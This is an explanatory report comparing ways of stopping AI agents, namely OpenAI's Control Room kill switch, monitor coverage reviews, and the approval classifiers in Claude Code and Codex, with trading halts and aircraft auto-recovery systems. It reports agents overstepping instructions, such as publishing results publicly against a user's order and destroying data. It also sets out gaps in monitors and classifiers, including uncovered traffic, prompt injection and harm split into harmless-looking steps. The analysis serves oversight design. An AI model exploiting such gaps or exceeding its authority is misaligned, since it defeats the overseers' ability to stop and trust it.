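The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which stores recent authorisations so that the system doesn't need a new check for every request. If a job requests output 100 times a second and an engine reuses each authorisation for 30 seconds, the engine needs one check instead of 3,000, but it may keep serving the job for up to 30 seconds after Control Room receives an order to stop it. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero, which would require Control Room either to handle far more checks or to notify the engines as soon as an order arrives.

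If Control Room breaks down, the engines refuse all inference requests until it returns, so an attacker or a misbehaving agent can't get unsupervised output by disabling it. By the November announcement, this already applied to research with frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to its other research within days.

But an attacker who wants only to disrupt OpenAI could stop its research by taking down this one service, and an ordinary software fault could do the same. Such interruptions are easier to accept in research than in many other settings, because pausing an experiment rarely endangers anyone.

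### What a stop leaves running

The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order, so they exclude the time a monitor needs to find the problem and the time a person or the monitoring system needs to decide. Diario TI notes that OpenAI has not specified how long after detection an order arrives, and has not explicitly linked Control Room to the failed stop in September. If that stop failed because of faulty job code, a check in the engines would avoid the problem, but Control Room would not have helped if the monitor never sent the order.

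Even an immediate order comes too late when a single request does all the damage, as at PocketOS. When an order arrives in time, Control Room cuts off only the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the underlying research process may keep running after a stop. For example, if an agent has started a program that copies files to another server, the program can finish copying without any more output from the model. To stop it, an overseer would need to end the process, block its network connection or revoke the credentials it is using. OpenAI calls the job terminated, but the intervention is closer to revoking access, because the job loses its authorisation to use the model.

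A stop also can't undo what the agent has already done. During the internal use that led to the session monitor, a user told the long-running model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The results were for a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from an Anthropic model that had read the submission and adopted its method.

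Control Room covers only OpenAI's research infrastructure, so the 35-second figure does not apply to models that customers use. OpenAI says its customer-facing systems are more centralised and that it can already take models on them offline quickly, but it has not said how long this takes.

### How much the monitors cover

METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring between July 21 and August 11. CNA reports that, for agents running on GPT-5.5 or a more powerful model, METR estimated the system could examine only about 75% to 94% of internal traffic. A monitor cannot send a stop order about activity it does not examine, which by that estimate was about 6% to 25% of the traffic.

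Coverage limits the benefit of even a very accurate monitor:

share of all harmful activity caught = share covered × share caught where the monitor operates

If a monitor covered 75% to 94% of traffic and caught 90% of the harmful activity it examined, it would catch about 68% to 85% of all harmful activity, assuming harm is equally common in covered and uncovered traffic. That share would be lower if agents misbehaved more often in uncovered traffic or could move their work there.

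OpenAI had earlier reported a much smaller gap. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company said that less than 0.1% of traffic from internal coding agents was outside monitoring, mostly in custom or local set-ups. The two figures may be compatible, because OpenAI and METR may have counted different agents or defined coverage differently. At 99.9% coverage, the same monitor would catch almost 90% of harmful activity, so the expected protection depends heavily on which figure is used.

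The reviewers also found several weaknesses that agents could in principle have used to escape monitoring or security restrictions. OpenAI says it has since fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

Each organisation sent one researcher, and the two had unusually close access for an outside review, including internal code, documents and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose anything it removed.

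They assessed the system as it stood on July 21 and earlier, before OpenAI had finished extending it, so their estimate does not measure the August system or Control Room. It is still a reason to check OpenAI's later claims about coverage, particularly since the company's earlier figure was much more favourable than theirs.

Doan reports that models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were also involved in breaches in the months before September's incident. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, which helps an assessor judge how the agents might misbehave. To compare how well the companies could stop their agents, an assessor would also need to know what each monitor covers, whether it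 can order a pause and how quickly the pause takes effect.

### Letting the monitor decide

OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It has moved some way towards this. On September 2, it told members of Congress that a person decides what happens after an alert. Later that month, it expected the run that reached the outside chatbot to stop automatically. Since November, it has described a monitoring system that can itself send a stop order to Control Room, depending on how severe the problem is. All its reinforcement-learning jobs with frontier models now have a monitor, according to Diario TI.

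The table below shows the estimated benefit of removing the human decision, assuming one harmful action per second from the moment the monitoring system surfaces the activity. In the first three rows, the alert takes as long as OpenAI's target allows. In the last row, it takes 15 minutes, as the September alert did.

| How the job stops | Time to alert | Time to decide | Time to cut off output | Harmful actions |
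|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff use the full review period | 30 min | 30 min | 35 s | 3,635 |
| Staff use the full review period, with no cache delay | 30 min | 30 min | 0 s | 3,600 |
| The monitor orders the stop with the alert | 30 min | 0 min | 35 s | 1,835 |
| The monitor orders the stop with a faster alert | 15 min | 0 min | 35 s | 935 |

Eliminating the cache delay prevents 35 actions, while letting the monitor give the order prevents 1,800. Once the monitor can give the order, nearly all the remaining delay comes from producing the alert, so OpenAI would gain more by speeding up the investigators than the switch.

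Whether the monitor should have this authority also depends on its false alarms. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is true, *H* the extra harm that would occur if the system waited for a person, and *C* the cost of a wrongful stop. Stopping at once is worthwhile on average if:

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose a wrongful stop wastes $10,000 of computing time, and waiting for staff would allow $1 million of extra harm if the alarm were true. Stopping immediately is worthwhile if more than about 1% of such alarms are true. If waiting would allow only $10,000 of extra harm, more than half of the alarms would have to be true. This difference is a good reason to limit automatic shutdown to severe issues, provided the monitor can tell which issues are severe.

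OpenAI has not published the figures needed to estimate *p*. CIOL reports that the company has not disclosed how often Control Room has stopped jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts, and no independent test results are available. A wrongful stop would also do more damage to some jobs than to others. Long training runs normally save their progress at intervals, so a run that had saved a minute earlier would lose little work, but an evaluation that had to start again could lose days.

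## Models that approve or block an agent's individual actions

Some automated overseers are narrower than Control Room, which cuts off a whole research job. They review one proposed action at a time and block it if it looks too risky. Anthropic built one called auto mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI has a similar system, Auto-review, for its coding agent, Codex. In both products, a model makes decisions the user used to make. It does so before the agent acts, so it could in principle have stopped the PocketOS deletion.

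### Why human approval is a weak baseline

Claude Code originally asked its user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of these requests. A few months later, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic attributes the high approval rate to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after clicking "approve" many times.

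The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because if 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to refuse, but they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same throughout.

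The testers caught only six dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, and 110 dangerous commands would still have got through.

The testers worked in a test environment, where mistakes mattered less to them than they would to engineers working on their own company's systems. The study therefore probably understates how carefully people review commands when mistakes could harm them. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action.

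Anthropic reports that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval prompts. In those sessions, the agent's actions would go unreviewed unless a model reviewed them.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves. The company recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to be serious.

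### How auto mode decides

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August. In current versions, it is the usual starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. It sorts actions into three groups:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. So do actions that the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule.
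2. Most file edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control, which records every change.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each action. This group includes most shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), web requests, edits outside the project and the starting of sub-agents.

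Some users have rules that approve every shell command. Claude Code suspends such broad rules in auto mode because they would let the commands that can do the most damage bypass the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions the agent has taken or proposed. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also withholds tool outputs, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. A separate detector scans those outputs and warns the agent if they appear to contain an attack.

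Anthropic also tried giving the classifier different inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. When it was given only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Withholding the tool results can leave the classifier without facts it needs. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent tries to cancel a particular job number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the number or guessed it. Claude Code now gathers some of the missing facts itself. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved changes to the code, it checks whether there are any and shows the classifier the result, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

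The classifier checks each action against a list of forbidden categories, such as mass deletion, disabling logs and changing live systems without authorisation. It then checks whether an exception applies and whether the user authorised that specific action. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise the agent to delete branches that other people share.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second reasons through the same material and can reverse the block.

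### What happens after a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent keeps running. Claude Code tells it to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

Some runs have no user to ask. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code ended such runs when they reached the limit. According to Anthropic's later documentation, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. This keeps false alarms from ending long jobs, but it also gives more chances to an agent that keeps attempting something dangerous. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous attempts and judged each one independently, the chance of at least one getting through would be 43% in three attempts and 84%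 in ten. The real increase should be smaller, because a classifier that has refused an action once will probably tend to refuse it again.

Here the overseer can only hold a single action before it happens. After a wrongful stop, the agent usually has to retry once. If the retry costs ten cents and the action could do $1,000 of damage, blocking is worthwhile even if only about one such alarm in 10,000 is true. To justify shutting down a research job, a much larger share of alarms would have to be true. A wrongful stop does more harm when the blocked action is urgent, as it was when safety filters refused to help Hugging Face investigate the attack on its servers.

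### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic published results from three test sets. The first contains real actions by agents its employees were using. The second contains overreaching actions from real sessions, which an employee had refused or a later review had flagged. The third contains artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| Error | Test cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
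|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless actions blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send out data missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Auto mode can have both a low false-alarm rate and a high miss rate because the first is measured on harmless actions and the second on dangerous ones. An approver that allowed everything would have no false alarms and miss every dangerous action. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 overreach in dangerous ways. At the published rates, auto mode would be right 99.6% of the time, but it would wrongly block about 400 harmless actions and allow 17 of the 100 dangerous ones.

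The second stage releases about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage blocks, but also about 11% of the overreaching ones. Without it, a session would on average reach 20 false refusals after about 235 checked actions, compared with 5,000 when both stages run. Users interrupted that often might go back to skipping the checks.

The 17% figure rests on about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the user as having consented to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a PR (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

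*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness directly, using 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose limits were not. The agent's responses included 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of those that exceeded the user's authority. One reason was that 36.8% of all the actions were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never checks. Among the 160 actions it did check, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. The researchers attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to their deliberately ambiguous requests. The results therefore don't estimate the error rate in everyday use, but they suggest that auto mode protects users least when instructions are vague.

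In one check reported in *Ajar* (2026), auto mode allowed every action that the researchers had explicitly requested in the user's message. This is partly intended, since users sometimes have good reasons to ask for something risky, but it leaves them with little protection against their own mistakes. Anthropic has made an exception for sending code or secrets to outsiders, which the classifier is meant to block even when the user asks for it.

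Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, has also tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more context about the systems it was protecting, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the attacks were new to Anthropic, so the improvement extended beyond examples it had already studied.

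Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 720 prompt-injection attempts, and none succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the latest Claude models ran without auto mode, so the test is weak evidence of how much the classifier contributed. Willison asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Later in August, the security researcher Rehberger reported attacks that worked in three or four out of five runs, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Five runs are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that attacks can succeed even though none did in the earlier test.

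### OpenAI's automatic review

Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access by default. Auto-review examines only requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times.

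The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of real internal use. This figure measures convenience rather than safety, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. The tested reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. This result isn't directly comparable with auto mode's 83%, because Anthropic took its cases from real sessions.

The two companies also disagree about what the approver should see. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the company's reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can therefore check where a job number came from, but it also reads text that an attacker or the agent may have written to influence it. OpenAI's testers misled it into approving some commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees.

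Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can then approve one refused action for a single retry. The reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse it again if the organisation's policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. In Claude Code, by contrast, a user can approve a blocked action manually.

### Judging effects instead of commands

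An approver may misjudge a command because its text doesn't show what it will do. The same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on the instructions stored in each project.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Shall We Approve?*) built a system that runs an agent's command before deciding whether to keep the changes. It saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command in a sandbox without network access and gives a separate model a short report of what changed. If that model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, the system restores the saved copy and tells the agent why. The median approval took 3.2 seconds.

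The researchers compared this system with auto mode on two sets of tasks. On 682 ordinary development tasks with a hidden danger, harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 10.0% with their system instead. On 102 tasks in which a seemingly harmless tool did the damage, harm occurred in 62.7% with auto mode and 6.9% with their system. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model as the agent, so the comparison tests auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic sells.

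They also wrote a harmless version of each of the 102 tasks, with the same request and the same command. Their approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions without the report of what changed, and 1.0% with it. The report reduced both kinds of error, which a stricter threshold could not have done.

This method works only for effects that the system can reverse, which is why the sandbox has no network access. The method would be hard to use for an agent whose job is to send emails or make payments.

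### Harm spread over many actions

A classifier that judges actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up gradually. Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space, and the agent deletes 500 old files one by one. Each file looks unnecessary, but together they are the company's only record of last year's orders. The classifier may see the earlier deletions in the session, but it blocks the next one only if it finds something wrong with that deletion.

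If a user tells Claude Code not to publish anything, the classifier treats that as a reason to block attempts to publish. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and the classifier can lose the instruction when that happens. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to set a fixed rule instead.

Dividing the work among agents can also hide its purpose. A sub-agent receives its task from the main agent, but the task looks like a user's request to the classifier watching the sub-agent. Anthropic's auto mode therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over and reviews the sub-agent's actions when the sub-agent finishes. If the review finds a problem, auto mode warns the main agent but doesn't discard the results.

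The published error rates don't measure how well approvers handle harm of this kind. Wu and colleagues note that neither of their test sets includes an attacker who splits a harmful change into harmless-looking steps. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make requests that look innocent, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't review actions. They recommend additional monitoring, including of the model's reasoning. A monitor that reviews whole sessions, as OpenAI's does, is more likely to detect the connection between the 500 files, but many of them may be gone by then.

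## Automatic trading halts and the kill switches of brokers

Stock and futures exchanges used automated systems to stop other automated systems long before AI agents existed. After the crash of 1987, US exchanges adopted circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount. Brokers, which send orders to the exchanges, must also run automatic controls that block faulty orders. Exchanges and brokers have decades of experience with automatic stops, including some that failed.

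### The five-second pause of May 6, 2010

In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US share and futures prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reported on their investigation in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010). A mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

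This rule made the program sell faster as trading volume rose. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and then resold them, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sped up even though few investors wanted to buy. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' finding that at 2:45:28 p.m. buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day.

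At that moment, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused trading in the E-mini. Its system guards against chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level. One sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. If executing these orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, the system stops matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders. An auction then uses the collected orders to set a reopening price, and normal trading resumes.

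Duffy (2010), in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, told Congress that the E-mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second before trading paused. It reopened at about 1,056.75 and rose more than 40 points in three minutes. No person could have detected the fall and stopped trading that quickly.

The regulators concluded that a pause can give traders time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset. Duffy, CME's executive chairman, who had an interest in defending its system, said the pause helped the recovery. The timing supports him, because the E-mini stopped falling at the pause while share prices kept dropping. But he also said buyers returned just before the pause, so prices might have rebounded without it. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on stopping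 it.

The pause covered one product on one exchange. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 other securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in some shares, but orders then went to venues with fewer buyers, and Duffy said this made some declines worse. Many trading firms' own systems had also paused when prices moved past preset limits, which protected each firm but removed buyers the market needed.

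### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital lost over $460 million because it didn't stop its own software in time. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to an update of Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still contained an old function, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on.

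The old function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere and didn't retest the function. When the market opened, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders to the market for customer orders that Knight had already filled. From 212 customer orders, it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

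Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

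Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about one second. A control could have blocked further orders at that point without diagnosing the fault. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build such a control.

Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too. The staff had far more time than anyone had at PocketOS, but they tried to repair the system before stopping it. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

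The exchanges were less able than Knight to recognise the problem. They could see unusual prices and volumes, but only Knight's own records showed that it had already filled the customers' orders. Knight's trading contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 of the 154 stocks, so a halt triggered by large price moves would have missed many of the others.

### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The SEC had already adopted a rule for this kind of failure. Rule 15c3-5, which it published in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system. Their controls must be reasonably designed to block several kinds of order before it reaches the market:

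- orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset total of credit or capital;
- orders with an unreasonable price or size, whether singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates;
- orders that break legal requirements, such as orders for securities the customer may not trade.

Brokers must automate the checks before a trade if any electronic system helps to execute the order, according to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). They may use manual checks only when people handle the order entirely by hand.

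The broker must also keep direct and exclusive control of the checks, except for some regulatory checks that it may assign to another broker. It may use software from an outside supplier, but the supplier must be independent of the customer whose orders the software checks. Only the broker can adjust a customer's credit limit during the day, so a customer in a hurry can't raise it to get a trade through. Similarly, an agent should not be able to waive the delay on its own deletions.

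The rule lets each broker set its own limits, but the broker must be able to explain its choice. A very high limit would rarely interrupt legitimate trading but would allow large losses. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, recommends testing whether the limits would stop erroneous orders in different scenarios.

Brokers must review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply. Knight had carried out reviews, and its chief executive had signed a certificate five months before the loss. The initial assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight checked orders before they entered the router, but had no adequate check on the orders leaving it. OpenAI's Control Room avoids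 a similar gap by checking jobs at the inference engines instead of relying on each job's code.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule (SEC, 2013). The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Blocking one order does little harm if the alarm is false, because the broker can correct the order or raise the limit and send it again. Disconnecting a router interrupts every customer who depends on it, but when losses are running at $10 million a minute, it can be worthwhile even on weak evidence.

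### The repeated halts of August 24, 2015

After the Flash Crash, US exchanges introduced automatic pauses for individual securities. The current system, called limit up-limit down, prevents trades outside a price band, as the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) explains. The band follows the security's average price over the preceding five minutes. For a fall across the whole market, Sidley Austin's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) gives three thresholds:

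| What triggers the halt | What stops | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Trading can't take place within the price band for 15 seconds | One security | 5 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close | The whole market | 15 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 13% | The whole market | 15 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 20% | The whole market | The rest of the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each occur only once a day, and not after 3:25 p.m.

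On August 24, 2015, heavy selling at the opening set off 1,278 trading pauses in individual securities. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange like company stock. Those products averaged more than three pauses each, while 80% of exchange-traded products had none.

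Late openings at the NYSE made many funds harder to value. The exchange opens some shares partly by hand on volatile days. By 9:35, five minutes into the trading day, it had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it lists, according to the SEC staff's research note *Equity Market Volatility*. But late openings can't fully explain the funds' price swings, because a large fund that tracks Nasdaq companies also swung sharply, although all Nasdaq-listed shares opened on schedule.

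Reopening auctions work only if enough buyers and sellers take part. SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting* reports that Eric Noll, chief executive of the brokerage Convergex, told the committee that market makers often stayed out of these auctions, which kept the cycle of halts going. These firms normally offer to buy and sell throughout the day. Without them, an auction can have few buyers and set a poor price, and trading can soon reach the edge of the band again.

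The market-wide breaker, meanwhile, followed its rule correctly but didn't trigger. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the staff note's summary, attributes this to out-of-date prices in the S&P 500 index. The published index fell only 5.2%, while a large fund that tracks it fell 7.8%. The index used prices from each company's main exchange, and until the NYSE opened a share, the latest such price was Friday's close.

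It isn't clear that the missed halt did any harm. The tracking fund reached its low by 9:35 and had risen above its opening price by 9:40. A 15-minute halt at the low would have lasted well past the recovery, when investors might no longer have needed it.

Regulators kept the pauses but later changed their details. To avoid unnecessary pauses, the SEC (2016) changed the price that the bands start from when a security doesn't trade in its opening auction. The SEC (2017) then approved a new reopening process that lets the main exchange extend a pause if it can't reopen the security in an orderly way, while other venues wait. One commenter expected this to reduce the chance of another halt soon after reopening. However, traders can no longer count on a pause ending after five minutes.

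### China's breaker and the magnet effect

China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From the start of January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On January 4, the index fell 5%, trading paused, and the index reached the 7% limit within minutes of reopening. On January 7, the index hit both limits again, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The securities regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

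The regulator said that the breaker had produced a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before an expected halt and so bring it closer, but that it had not caused the fall. Suppose an investor needs cash today and the index is down 4.5%. Waiting for a better price is risky because the market might close soon, so the investor sells at once. Other investors do the same, and their sales push the index down 5%, which triggers the pause. After the pause, the final limit is only two percentage points away, so the incentive to sell is even stronger.

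Economists had described this danger long before 2016. In Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's 1994 model, an approaching halt can lead traders to sell earlier, which increases price swings and makes the halt more likely. The evidence from real markets is mixed. Goldstein and Kavajecz studied October 27, 1997, when the US circuit breakers halted trading for the first time, and found that traders hurried to trade as the halt approached. In Taiwan, where daily limits restrict how far each share's price can move, Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower one. Abad and Pascual found no such "magnet effect" in Spain, where reaching a limit starts an auction of about five minutes.

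In these studies, it is hard to separate the effect of fear of a halt from the effect of the bad news that made prices fall. Prices can fall faster near a threshold just because investors are still learning how bad the news is. Differences in how long trading stops may also explain some of the disagreement between the studies. A trader who misses the chance to sell before a five-minute auction loses much less than one who is shut out for the day. But the Spanish, Taiwanese and American markets differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove this.

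The US circuit breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, each time after a fall of 7%. The market didn't reach the 13% threshold on any of those days, which shows that a market-wide halt doesn't inevitably lead to a second one. The six-point gap between the two thresholds may have helped prevent a second halt, since it left more room to trade after reopening than China's two-point gap.

### What exchanges allow the machine to do

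Exchanges give machines only a narrow decision. People choose the threshold, the length of the halt and the reopening procedure in advance, usually in published rules. The machine only checks whether the threshold has been crossed, and it can't halt trading for a new reason or punish the trader responsible. Most halts last seconds or minutes. Outside US trading hours, for instance, CME pauses S&P 500 futures for two minutes if they move more than 3.5% within an hour, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

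These rules are easiest to enforce when one operator controls all the trading. The E-mini trades only on CME's electronic platform, so one pause stops all trading in it. US shares trade on many venues, and a halt at one can send orders to the others unless they all stop together. CME therefore halts its S&P 500 futures during US trading hours only when the share market's circuit breaker triggers, as CME Group's *S&P 500 Price Limits* explains. An AI agent that uses several cloud services is more like a share than an E-mini contract, because no single service can stop all of its activity.

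Prices also give trading halts a trigger that everyone can measure, although August 24 showed that the measurement can go wrong. An agent's spending and deletions are similarly easy to count. But a simple threshold can't determine whether an agent is stealing data or running a legitimate security test, because that requires judgement.

Publishing the threshold helps investors plan for a trading halt, even if some rush to trade before it. An agent trying to avoid detection can use a published limit to stay below it, so publishing the limit is safe only if any behavior below it is tolerable.

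A pause that ends automatically only helps if something changes during it. During the five-second pause on May 6, traders could submit new orders, which the auction used to find a new price. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports an advisory committee's warning that five seconds may be too short when traders must absorb major news. Knight's router would have resumed sending faulty orders after a pause of any length, because waiting could not repair its code. OpenAI's agents likewise got back onto the internet after the July restart, so a pause for a misbehaving agent should not end automatically.

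## Aircraft systems that take control from the pilot: Auto GCAS and MCAS

A trading halt can leave a market idle while people work out what went wrong, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so a system that intervenes has to move the controls itself. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground, and the US Air Force credits it with saving 12 pilots. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX, and its errors contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Both systems acted without the pilot's approval, but their designers limited that authority in very different ways.

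### A recovery at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), ground collisions account for about half of all F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths. AFRL developed Auto GCAS with Lockheed Martin, and the Air Force introduced it on F-16s in 2014 and on F-35s in 2019.

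Earlier systems only warned the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that false alarms made pilots trust the warnings less, and that an unconscious pilot couldn't respond to them. A disoriented pilot might respond with the wrong manoeuvre.

Auto GCAS flies the recovery itself. The NASA engineer who managed its flight tests, Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describes how it works:

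1. The system measures the aircraft's position and motion.
2. It scans a digital map of the terrain ahead and keeps the highest point at each distance.
3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, including the delay before the aircraft responds.
4. When that path would barely clear the terrain, the system checks its own data and takes control.
5. The autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
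6. Once the danger has passed, the pilot gets control back.

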